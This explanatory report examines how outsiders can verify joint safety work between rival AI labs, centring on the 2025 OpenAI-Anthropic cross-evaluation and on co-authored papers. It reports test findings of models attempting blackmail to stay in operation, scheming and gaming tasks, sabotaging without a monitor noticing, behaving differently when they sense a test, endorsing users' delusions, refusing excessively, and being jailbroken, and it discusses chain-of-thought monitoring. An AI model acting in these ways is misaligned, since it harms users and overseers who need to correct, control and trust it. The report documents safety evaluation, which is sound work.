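# Joint safety work between rival AI labs: can it be verified, and what counts as public evidence

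## What a joint safety effort is and why outsiders struggle to see one

Joint safety work between rival AI labs is cooperation on AI safety among companies that otherwise compete to build the most capable systems. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. Companies announce such work in press releases and shared papers, and journalists report on it, but people outside the companies rarely see it happen, so they have to judge from the public record whether the cooperation is real and whether it changes anything.

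A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Safety includes alignment, but also preventing criminals from using a model to plan an attack and thieves from stealing the model.

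### Why rivals might cooperate, or only say so

Testing a model for months is expensive, and the lab may lose its lead in the meantime. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, described this as a collective action problem. All the labs would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to do better by cutting corners. Once one lab tests less to move faster, the others have a reason to do the same. The argument assumes that coming first is worth a good deal, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield conceded that this may not be true in AI.

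They put the choice as a simple inequality. Let p be the probability, in one lab's eyes, that its rival will take care. The lab's payoff is a if both take care, b if it takes care alone, c if it alone cuts corners, and d if both do. The lab should take care when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Suppose a lab's payoff is 3 if both labs take care (a), 0 if only it does (b), 2 if only its rival does (c) and 1 if neither does (d). With these invented numbers, the lab should take care if it puts the chance that its rival will too (p) above one half. If the damage from mutual carelessness lowers d to 0.5, a chance above one third is enough. But if c is 4 and the other payoffs keep their original values, no amount of trust is enough. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that favour cooperation, one for each term: high trust (p), shared upside (a), low exposure to loss when a rival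 does not reciprocate (b), low advantage from cheating (c) and shared downside (d).

Evidence about a rival's conduct has its effect by changing p, so the labs need it as much as the public does. Brundage likewise argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that playing safe is easier for a developer that knows others are doing so.

In later models, the rivals react to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose a development speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk grows with the gap. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and the firms turn to pacing, deliberately slowing capability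 gains so that safety work can keep up. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are stable and the same firms might settle into either. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

Shared danger does not remove the temptation to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that each count only their own share of the common risk but keep the whole benefit of moving sooner. In its main three-lab calibration, removing the commercial prize for leading closes 65 percent of the gap between racing and coordination, averaged over whether the prize or the neglected risk is removed first. The figure is 44 percent under a different assumption about how often labs run at full speed.

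Some safety work is easier to share because it gives no lab much competitive advantage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares it to the safety information and standards on which Boeing and Airbus collaborate while competing for the same customers. Labs also have a reputational reason to share, since a serious accident at one would probably reduce public trust in the others.

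A lab gains from merely appearing to cooperate, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the cooperation is real. The lab gets public credit and can tell legislators that the industry is already dealing with the problem. Askell and colleagues note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to pre-empt government, with mixed results. They contrast the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and has the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor the scheme and impose sanctions. A lab that cooperates in earnest also wants the credit, so outsiders can't tell from this motive whether a lab's claim is true.

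### Four levels of claim

In this report, a joint safety effort is safety work to which two or more rival labs each contribute staff, access, data or money. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists possible forms, including testing models together, telling each other about incidents and near misses, pooling computing power for safety work, and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold.

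In a parallel commitment, several labs make the same promise, but each carries it out alone. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. A shared text like this can be useful because it gives outsiders one standard to hold all seventeen companies to. Still, each company can keep or break its promise without any action by the others.

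A joint announcement shows that the labs had contact and agreed on some wording. The work it describes may be joint or separate, or may not have started.

Claims also differ in how much joint work they describe. For example, two invented rival labs, Alder and Birch, might both worry that their models behave well only when they detect a test.

| Level of claim | What Alder and Birch did | What would support it |
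|---|---|---|
| Contact: they talked | Their safety chiefs met monthly to discuss the problem | Dates and topics, confirmed by both labs |
| Exchange: something passed between them | Alder gave Birch 400 test scenarios, and Birch sent back its model's results | The scenarios, or matching accounts of what each lab sent and received |
| Joint work: they made something together | Researchers from both labs designed a better test | A paper or dataset that states who did what |
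| Effect: a lab changed what it does | Birch held back a model that failed the new test | A dated record of the decision and the reasons for it |

Proof of one level is not proof of the next. Monthly meetings may produce nothing, and a good paper may not change either lab's release schedule. The levels also don't always come in order. Birch might have delayed its model after seeing the results of Alder's 400 scenarios, without any joint research. Effect is the hardest level to establish because, even with a dated decision, an outsider has to work out whether Birch would have delayed the model anyway.

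News coverage can easily make one company's description of its own activity look like an agreement among several. Claims Journal ran a Bloomberg story of 15 September 2026 as *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), which attributes the claim to OpenAI. The next day, Kitson (2026) retold the Bloomberg report under the headline *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*.

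### Kinds of public evidence

The weakest evidence is a statement by one party, no matter how many articles repeat it. Corroboration has to come from a source that did not get its information from that party.

Matching statements from both labs are better evidence than a statement from one, because a lab that invents a partnership with a named rival risks a denial. But the two labs may have agreed on the wording beforehand, and both may benefit from it. A shared origin can be hard to spot. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Although the petition looks independent of the companies, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows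 for safety slowdown*. The signatures may well reflect the employees' own views, but the text is not independent of OpenAI.

An artefact is something the cooperation produced, such as a paper, a dataset or testing software. Outsiders can read it and sometimes rerun it. It is good evidence that work took place but weaker evidence of who did it, since a list of authors does not show how they divided the work.

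A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the labs that has access to test their models or check their practices. Its statements are stronger evidence than a lab's own if it saw enough and was free to publish what it found, but only slightly stronger if the lab chose what to show it.

The last kind of evidence is an act that a lab could fake only at a loss to itself, such as giving a competitor access to an unreleased model. The strength of each kind of evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the effort were real than if it were not.

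### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it does not itself change anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) shows when such statements can still be informative. In its example, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but an employer does not. A high-ability Sally gets 2 from a demanding job and 0 from an easy one, while a low-ability Sally gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the easy one. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can ask her. If a low-ability Sally also got 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better and nobody checks the work, both types would say "high" and the employer would learn nothing from asking.

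A lab that tells the public it works with its rivals on safety is close to that second Sally, because it would like people to believe the claim whether or not it is true. Its incentives can be quite different when it talks to a rival in private. If Birch finds a flaw that Alder's model shares, and an accident at either lab would hurt both, Birch gains by describing the flaw accurately. The labs can therefore talk honestly with each other even when their public statements about those talks carry very little information.

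Some public statements can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin also discuss speakers who want to exaggerate only a little, whose vague claims can be credible where precise ones would not be. They add that people seem to lie less in practice than game theory suggests.

A costly signal does more. The everyday example is a warranty, which costs the maker of a reliable machine little and the maker of an unreliable one a lot. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to make good on them, and describes four mechanisms:

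- **Tying hands** means making a commitment in public. Alder and Birch might promise to publish their test results by June.
- **Sunk costs** fall at the outset, as when the two labs pay for a shared testing facility.
- **Installment costs** fall later and keep falling, for example if both labs agree to admit inspectors every quarter.
- **Reducible costs** also fall at the outset, but the sender can recover them over time. A lab might spend heavily on making its models easier to interpret and later win customers who value that.

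Tying hands is the most doubtful of the four in this setting, because a lab loses nothing by breaking a public promise if nobody can tell that it has. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, but the wording leaves OpenAI plenty of room to decide that no rival qualifies. A promise to publish results by June is more modest, but it is a far better signal because outsiders can tell whether the lab has kept it.

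An expensive act is evidence of cooperation only if it costs a lab that is pretending more than it costs a lab that is sincere. If Alder would have built the testing facility for its own use, outsiders can't learn anything about its dealings with Birch from what it spent.

### Why the record is thin

Some of the secrecy is commercial. Research results, datasets and code are hard to separate from product plans, as Askell and colleagues observed when they tried to explain why labs did so little explicit joint research in 2019. Some is for security, since a detailed account of how two labs tested a model's knowledge of weapons could help someone misuse the model. CSET lists this conflict between openness and security among the main drawbacks of costly signals. Legal risk also makes labs cautious, and Felstead finds that the mere possibility of action under competition law may deter them from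 collaborating.

So outsiders can't tell from a blank public record whether a joint effort exists. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had been discussing such a body even before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Until that report, outsiders would have seen the same silence whether or not the talks were happening. Silence becomes informative only when a lab has said what it will publish and when. If Alder and Birch have published nothing by the end of June, for example, that counts against them.

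### Verifiable claims since 2020

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gave the fullest early treatment of how outsiders could check what AI developers say about themselves. The report grew out of an April 2019 workshop, when dozens of organisations had published non-binding ethics principles and critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing". It proposed that developers instead make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to be false and to be tested with evidence and arguments. One question it aimed to answer was whether a developer can verify that its competitors will follow best practices and not cut corners.

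Many claims are too vague to verify. Outsiders can check a promise to follow a specified protocol for handling data, but they can hardly check a promise to act in line with society's interests. "We work with our rivals on safety" is closer to the second promise until the speaker says which level of claim it means.

When a claim depends on secret material, Brundage and colleagues proposed third-party auditing. An outside auditor gets access to the material and tells the public whether the developer's claim is accurate, without publishing the material. They also borrowed a format for arguing a case from the nuclear and aviation industries, which separates the claim, the evidence and the argument that connects them. If Alder claims to have tested Birch's model, the evidence might be access logs, and the argument would have to explain why those logs could not exist without the tests. Brundage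 and colleagues also wrote that some important claims cannot be verified.

Miles Brundage later left OpenAI and founded AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Kahn (2026) reported its launch in January 2026 in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. AVERI is mostly a think tank, though it plans some pilot audits. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), sets out four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and level 2, which relies less on companies' own statements, is the near-term goal for the leading developers. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. According to the paper, labs that let assessors in usually do so under private contracts, and can influence the timing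 and scope of the work as well as what the assessors publish.

Testing has moved faster than auditing in one respect. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an arrangement in which, as three Google DeepMind researchers put it, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This prevents Google from training its model on those prompts.

These tools mostly cover one company at a time, but the facts about a joint effort are spread across two or more. An auditor with access to Alder could confirm that it sent Birch 400 scenarios, but would need the same access to Birch to learn whether anyone there ran them.

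## The 2025 exchange of safety tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

On 27 August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a report on safety tests it had run on the other's models, so outsiders have two accounts of the exchange.

### How the labs set up the tests

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already public. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models can answer with or without this step, and OpenAI mostly ran them with it.

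The labs ran the tests in June and July, according to *Jailbreak or drug lab?*, an account of both reports by the German technology site heise. Each lab sent its prompts through the other's API, the interface that software developers use to send requests to a model. OpenAI used the public API, so its testers saw roughly what any paying customer sees. The main difference was that each lab relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the model, because they would have interfered with the tests. Such safeguards are typically filters that block dangerous requests or answers, but OpenAI did not say which ones the labs relaxed.

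Each lab used its own tests rather than a shared set. It ran them on its rival's models and, for comparison, on its own, and wrote up the results itself. OpenAI's report lists only the company as its author, so it doesn't show how many people OpenAI assigned to the work.

### What OpenAI found

Several of OpenAI's tests concerned the instruction hierarchy, the order in which a model should rank competing instructions. Built-in policy comes first, then the developer who has built a product on the model, then the user. In one test, a hidden message gives the model a password to protect, and a simulated user tries to get the model to reveal it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. In another test, a user tries over several messages to talk the model out of a rule in its hidden instructions. The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 and further ahead of the other models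 tested.

The labs' models differed most in how often they declined to answer factual questions. OpenAI tested for hallucination, which is when a model states something false as fact. It asked the models for details about real people, such as birth dates and spouses, and gave them short questions from a test called SimpleQA, without letting them look anything up. The Claude models refused as many as 70 percent of the questions and hallucinated little. On the questions about people, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused almost ten times less often. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also hallucinated more. GPT-4o did best on these questions.

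A model that refuses more questions may be no more accurate on the ones it answers. Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another declines 10 and gets 45 right and 45 wrong. Both are right half the time when they answer, but the second gives three times as many correct answers and three times as many false ones. OpenAI's SimpleQA results roughly followed this pattern, with o3 and the two Claude models having similar ratios of correct to incorrect answers.

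Refusals also varied by subject. Both Claude models declined a third of the history questions, but on music Opus 4 declined 62 percent and Sonnet 4 declined 81 percent. Opus 4 was right on half of the music questions it answered and Sonnet 4 on a quarter, which comes to about 19 and 5 correct answers, respectively, per 100 music questions asked. OpenAI added that these questions are almost trivial for the models when they can browse the web.

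OpenAI also tested jailbreaking, or getting a model to produce content that its developer prohibits. Its reasoning models resisted somewhat better than Claude, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak. But OpenAI's staff read through the errors on the main test and concluded that mistakes by the automated grader explained most of the gap between Claude and the reasoning models. The grader often marked a tactful redirection as a failure, and it misgraded Claude more than the other models.

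The last group of tests looked for scheming, which here covers lying, deliberately underperforming and gaming a task. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, to design 13 artificial situations that tempt a model to break a rule or deceive someone. In one, the model gets an impossible programming job, and the test checks whether it falsely claims to have finished. OpenAI ran each situation 100 times per model, calculated the share of runs in which the model schemed, and averaged the 13 shares.

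One extreme situation can distort such an average. A model that schemes every time in one situation and never in the other twelve scores 7.7 percent, the same as a model that schemes in 7.7 percent of runs in every situation. So OpenAI also counted the situations in which each model never schemed, schemed in under 5 percent of runs, or schemed in under half of runs. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least. Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini schemed more, and the two companies' models barely differed overall. In some runs, the reasoning of o3 and Opus 4 included remarks that the situation looked like a test, so they may have behaved differently than they would in real use.

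### What Anthropic found

Anthropic focused on how models behave in long and unusual conversations. An online summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes three methods. Agents built on Claude generated thousands of simulated interactions with the models. An investigator agent examined each model autonomously in 50 investigations of about 100 turns each. Staff also built fictional scenarios by hand in which a model had the chance to do something harmful, such as leak documents or deny someone medical care.

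Anthropic found no egregious misalignment in any model, and OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more likely than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks.

All the models showed some sycophancy, the tendency to please users by agreeing with them. In the most worrying cases, a model first challenged a simulated user's delusions and later endorsed them. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. Anthropic remained "somewhat concerned" about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3.

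All the models would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if the scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. All of them also sometimes reported their simulated employer for large-scale crime, and Opus 4 did so slightly more often than the others. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can sabotage a task without a monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded most often. Anthropic attributed this mainly to their greater general skill at long tasks. After adjustment for that skill, o4-mini was relatively good at sabotage.

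o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, about 4 percent in a set of extreme edge cases, against less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4.

### How far the results can be compared

Both labs warned that their tests did not treat the models equally. OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons". In the test where users try to talk a model out of a rule, OpenAI's human attackers had developed effective conversations against particular models, mainly OpenAI's own. OpenAI then replayed those conversations to Claude. Claude's lead on that test is less impressive than it looks, because nobody had searched for the wording that would work best on Claude. The scheming tests have a similar flaw, since OpenAI developed almost all of them against its own smaller reasoning models.

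OpenAI also tested its own models without the developer message, a separate message in which developers can normally give them instructions, because Claude has no equivalent. This affected scores on a test where the model plays a maths tutor who must not give away the answer. With the developer message restored, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75.

Anthropic's tests, by contrast, probably put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. According to the *Findings* summary, most used text-based set-ups that departed from OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have held back its reasoning models. Some relied on prefilling, where the tester writes the start of the model's reply, which outside users could not do through OpenAI's API. Claude models also did much of the summarising and scoring, and they may favour answers that resemble their own.

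These biases make a few of the results more convincing. o3 beat Opus 4 on most of Anthropic's measures, even though the set-up may have put o3 at a disadvantage, and Anthropic published this unflattering result. OpenAI reported that its own grader had been unfair to Claude. A lab that only wanted to look good would have had little reason to disclose either finding, though each lab may have felt safer being generous because it expected the same in return.

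The two labs measured different kinds of refusal, so their findings don't contradict each other, even though each concluded that the other's models refused too much. OpenAI counted how often a model declined to state a fact it was unsure of, while Anthropic counted how often a model turned down a request it should have accepted. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and a headline about "refusal rates" wouldn't show which was measured.

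### What outsiders can confirm

| Claim | Who makes it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab tested the other's public models in the summer of 2025 | Both labs | The two reports agree, and either lab could have denied a false claim |
| Each lab relaxed safeguards for the other | Both labs, in general terms | Nothing without access to company records |
| o3 does better than Opus 4 with reasoning | Both labs, from different tests | The two results support each other, though they measure different behaviour |
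| Claude refuses up to 70 percent of factual questions | OpenAI | Partly, by putting SimpleQA's public questions to the models |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini help with misuse too readily | Anthropic, and OpenAI accepts that its models needed improvement here | Partly, by running similar tests |
| The exercise improved Anthropic's testing tools | Anthropic | Nothing, because Anthropic did not name the improvement |

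The basic facts of the exchange are well supported, but the evidence for the individual scores is mostly the testing lab's own account. OpenAI's acceptance of the misuse finding is useful evidence for that finding, because OpenAI had a reason to dispute it and could have checked it on its own models.

An outsider could rerun some of the tests, but not the whole exercise. OpenAI published sample prompts and answers, and explained how it builds its questions about people from Wikidata, a public database. But it described only some of the 13 scheming situations, and its jailbreak test used 60 questions its staff had picked. An outsider with an ordinary account would also face the safeguards the labs had relaxed for each other, and would need both companies to keep the 2025 versions of the models available.

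Anthropic's methods later became easier to reuse. Petri, a free tool listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, uses AI agents to create test environments for other models, much as the agents in the exercise did. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has built its own tests on Petri. Outsiders can now run the same kind of test, which would show whether Anthropic's conclusions hold up in general but would not reproduce the 2025 scores.

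News coverage added almost no corroboration. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) appeared the same day and attributes its account to the companies' blog posts. Shorter retellings also give different impressions of o4-mini. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* groups it with o3 as roughly on a par with Claude, while eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* groups it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as most likely to comply with malicious prompts. Both may be fair, since Engadget was describing Anthropic's overall verdict and eWeek only the misuse tests.

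Accounts of the cooperation itself can also be inaccurate. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, says the labs used "a shared methodology", but each used its own.

### An exchange, with little sign of an effect

OpenAI called the exercise a "joint evaluation". The two reports show an exchange, the second level on the scale of contact, exchange, joint work and effect. Each lab gave the other access to its models with relaxed safeguards, and each received an outside assessment. They did not design a test together or write a joint report. The exercise still counts as a joint safety effort because both labs contributed staff and access.

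The labs gave up little by granting each other access, since any customer could buy access to these models and neither lab showed the other an unreleased one. Each lab mostly risked its reputation, because it let a competitor publish a list of its models' faults.

It is much harder to show that either lab did anything differently as a result. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5 on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse, all areas the exercise covered. But it had launched GPT-5 in early August, only weeks after the tests, and credited part of the progress on misuse to Safe Completions, its own training technique. It also wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found "generally align with our own active research priorities". If OpenAI was already working on them, it would probably have made the same improvements without Anthropic's help. OpenAI said the exercise gave it a chance to re-examine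 some of its internal tests, but it did not say which ones it changed.

Anthropic claimed a little more. heise quotes it as saying that OpenAI's findings helped it understand the limits of its own models, and that its work on OpenAI's models improved its tools. This is a vague claim about the exchange's effects. Petri might be one of the improved tools, though Anthropic could equally have built it for its own needs. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to name a test it changed and the result that prompted the change.

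The results were also already dated when they appeared, because they covered the models that had powered ChatGPT in early summer and not GPT-5, which had since replaced them.

### The quarrel over access to Claude

The two labs were in a commercial dispute while they cooperated on the tests. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API on 29 July 2025, four weeks before the reports came out. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model* gives that date and credits the story to WIRED, which published it on 1 August.

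Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its service to "build a competing product". Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes a WIRED story in which Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty accused OpenAI's technical staff of using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5. Nulty called this "a direct violation of our terms of service".

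Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI defended its activity as ordinary benchmarking and safety work. The activity WIRED described could fit either company's version. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing, and sensitive subjects such as self-harm and defamation.

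A lab needs such comparisons to find out whether its model is safer than a rival's, and also whether it is a better product. Access logs would look much the same in both cases. This hinders joint testing in practice, because a lab that opens its model to a competitor has to trust the competitor's account of what the prompts are for. It also makes private testing hard to credit as safety work. The August reports are more persuasive because both companies acknowledged the tests and published the results.

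The quarrel makes it less likely that the two companies worked together to invent or exaggerate the exchange, since they were publicly accusing and contradicting each other at the time. It is weaker evidence that they were committed to cooperating, because the tests took place in June and July. Most of the work was probably complete when the dispute became public, and publishing the results took little more effort. Both companies may even have welcomed friendlier coverage.

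Anthropic said it would keep giving access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but The Decoder noted that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify. Any further round of tests therefore depended on permission that either company could withdraw.

### The second round that fell through

OpenAI and Anthropic called the 2025 exercise a pilot. By early December 2026, they had not published a second pair of reports, although they seem to have come close to an agreement.

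In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* revealed the negotiations. A Chinese news item based on the story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* ("OpenAI and Anthropic are in talks to stress-test each other"), gives the proposed terms. Earlier in 2026, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for vulnerabilities and possible dangers. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

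*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors, reports that the companies got as far as drawing up a formal contract before abandoning the plan "for unknown reasons". It took this account from a podcast's summary of earlier reporting. The Chinese headline describes the talks as ongoing. These articles don't corroborate one another, because the Chinese item, and apparently the podcast too, drew on The Information's story. The terms in the Chinese item come from unnamed people with knowledge of the talks. An outsider can reasonably believe that the companies negotiated, but should be less sure of why they stopped.

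Ehsan suggests several reasons a lab's lawyers might have objected. The tests could expose trade secrets about where a model fails, or help a rival with distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. A written warning from a competitor might later be evidence in court that the lab knew of a danger and sold the model anyway. Elon Musk, who had proposed a similar scheme, said the liability in such a case "would be enormous".

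None of these reasons fully explains the outcome. Competitors could already buy access to the models, so the agreement would have added only a limited risk of distillation, and the promise not to keep data was presumably meant to reduce that risk. Fear of liability is more plausible. But Anthropic had already published such a warning in 2025, when it reported that three of OpenAI's models helped too readily with misuse, and OpenAI had agreed to that exercise. The lawyers may have judged the risk differently once they were considering a binding contract, or the companies may have disagreed about something else.

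The lack of a public second round shows that a successful pilot was not enough to create a regular, public arrangement, even between two labs that had both praised the result. In 2025, OpenAI had hoped that the exercise would illustrate "a valuable path to evaluate safety at an industry level". The labs could have continued testing each other's models privately. The lack of a public second round also does not cast doubt on the first, for which there is good evidence.

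Even a signed contract on the reported terms would have left out tests before launch, which matter most for a release decision. A rival that can test only commercial models finds their faults after the public has begun using them. It might then persuade the developer to fix or withdraw a model.

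## Research papers signed by authors from rival labs

In the paired reports of August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote up their own tests. Researchers from rival labs also publish papers together, which can look like closer cooperation because everyone has agreed to the same text. The work behind a shared byline can vary a lot, however. Of two publications from the summer of 2025, one was a statement of opinion with 41 authors, and the other reported experiments by several teams working on a method from Anthropic.

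### A position paper with 41 authors

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that an automated monitor can catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. They add that changes in training or design could make this text less revealing.

Of the 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. Meta and Amazon had one each, and six came from UK AISI. The rest came from smaller companies, research groups and universities. The lab employees included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

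The two first authors, Tomek Korbak of UK AISI and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, worked outside the frontier labs, though Apollo is the testing organisation that helped OpenAI design its scheming tests. The three senior authors were Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic. Having one senior author from each lab looks deliberate. It also suggests that people at all three labs did more than add their names, since senior authors usually help direct a paper.

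Four "expert endorsers" backed the paper without being authors: Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. According to a note on the first page, the views are those of the individual authors and "not necessarily of their affiliated institutions".

Korbak and Balesni's group made three recommendations to frontier developers:

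1. Develop standard tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's chain of thought.
2. Publish the results in system cards, the documents that labs release with new models to describe their abilities and risks.
3. Take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

If the scores fall during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model, or it might accept slightly lower scores in return for a large improvement in alignment. The group took no position on whether companies should show the chain of thought to users, because doing so might push companies to train models to write harmless-looking reasoning.

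An outsider can easily check the second recommendation by reading the system cards. The third is much harder to check, because a lab can consider a score and then ignore it.

### Shared work on an interpretability method

Interpretability researchers examine the inside of a model to work out how it arrives at its answers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (March 2025), writing for Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs, partial diagrams of the internal steps that lead a model to a particular output. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free code for making these graphs on openly available models. Participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme led the project with Decode Research, which runs the public interpretability website Neuronpedia.

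*The Circuits Research Landscape*, published in August with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, presents the results of wider work on the method. Its authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode, Goodfire (an interpretability company) and EleutherAI (an open research group).

Anthropic supplied the original method, and its Fellows built the main software library, Circuit Tracer. EleutherAI wrote a separate library, Attribute. Goodfire built its own internal version and used it to study how GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, compares numbers. Neuronpedia hosted an interface where users had generated more than 7,000 graphs.

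Google DeepMind's contribution is harder to isolate. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team there, co-wrote the introduction and the closing section on open problems. The first version of Circuit Tracer also used components from Gemma Scope, a set of tools that Google DeepMind had already released publicly.

The graphs depend on transcoders, which are simpler stand-ins for parts of a model. Lin (2025), writing for Neuronpedia in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, says that four teams divided the work of building and comparing eleven transcoder designs. Lin also credits Anthropic with spending significant time helping other organisations use its method. The groups released an updated Circuit Tracer, transcoders for two small models from Meta and Google, and EleutherAI's training code. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire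 also hosted a video course.

The teams reproduced many of Anthropic's findings but also found weaknesses in the method. Other researchers had reported evidence that models add numbers by arranging them on a helix and using trigonometry. The graphs did not recover this structure and instead showed something like a lookup table, with separate entries for different combinations of numbers. Many graphs left so much unexplained that the teams couldn't trace the important steps. Several of the new transcoder designs brought no clear improvement. The post is good evidence of shared technical work because its results are specific and include failures, and because Anthropic's own researchers helped write about the method's faults.

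### What a shared byline can prove

A shared byline is good evidence that the authors were in contact and agreed to the same text, since anyone falsely listed could have objected publicly. It does not show that their companies endorsed the text, shared data or ran experiments together.

Korbak and Balesni's group reported no new experiments and drew on publicly available work, so no lab had to show a rival anything secret. People from several labs produced the paper together, but a few may have written nearly all of it while the others sent comments.

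A contribution statement can narrow down who did what. Ameisen and colleagues mark eight of their 27 authors as core contributors. The August post lists who wrote each section, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote the one on open problems as a pair. Two names on a short section are much better evidence of shared work than two names among 41. The position paper identifies its first and senior authors, but doesn't describe what any of them did.

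A fuller statement would also cover access. If two hypothetical labs, Alder and Birch, published a joint test, they could state who designed the scenarios, who ran them on which models, and who at each lab saw the other's raw results. Staff at either lab could then dispute any specific claim that was wrong.

Affiliations can mislead because researchers change jobs. Mikulik signed the position paper for Anthropic, but its reference list includes an April 2025 Google DeepMind report that Mikulik co-wrote. Korbak signed for UK AISI and later co-wrote an OpenAI study with Carroll and colleagues. If someone changes labs before a paper comes out, both labs' names may appear on it without any arrangement between them. Noting where each author did the work would prevent this confusion.

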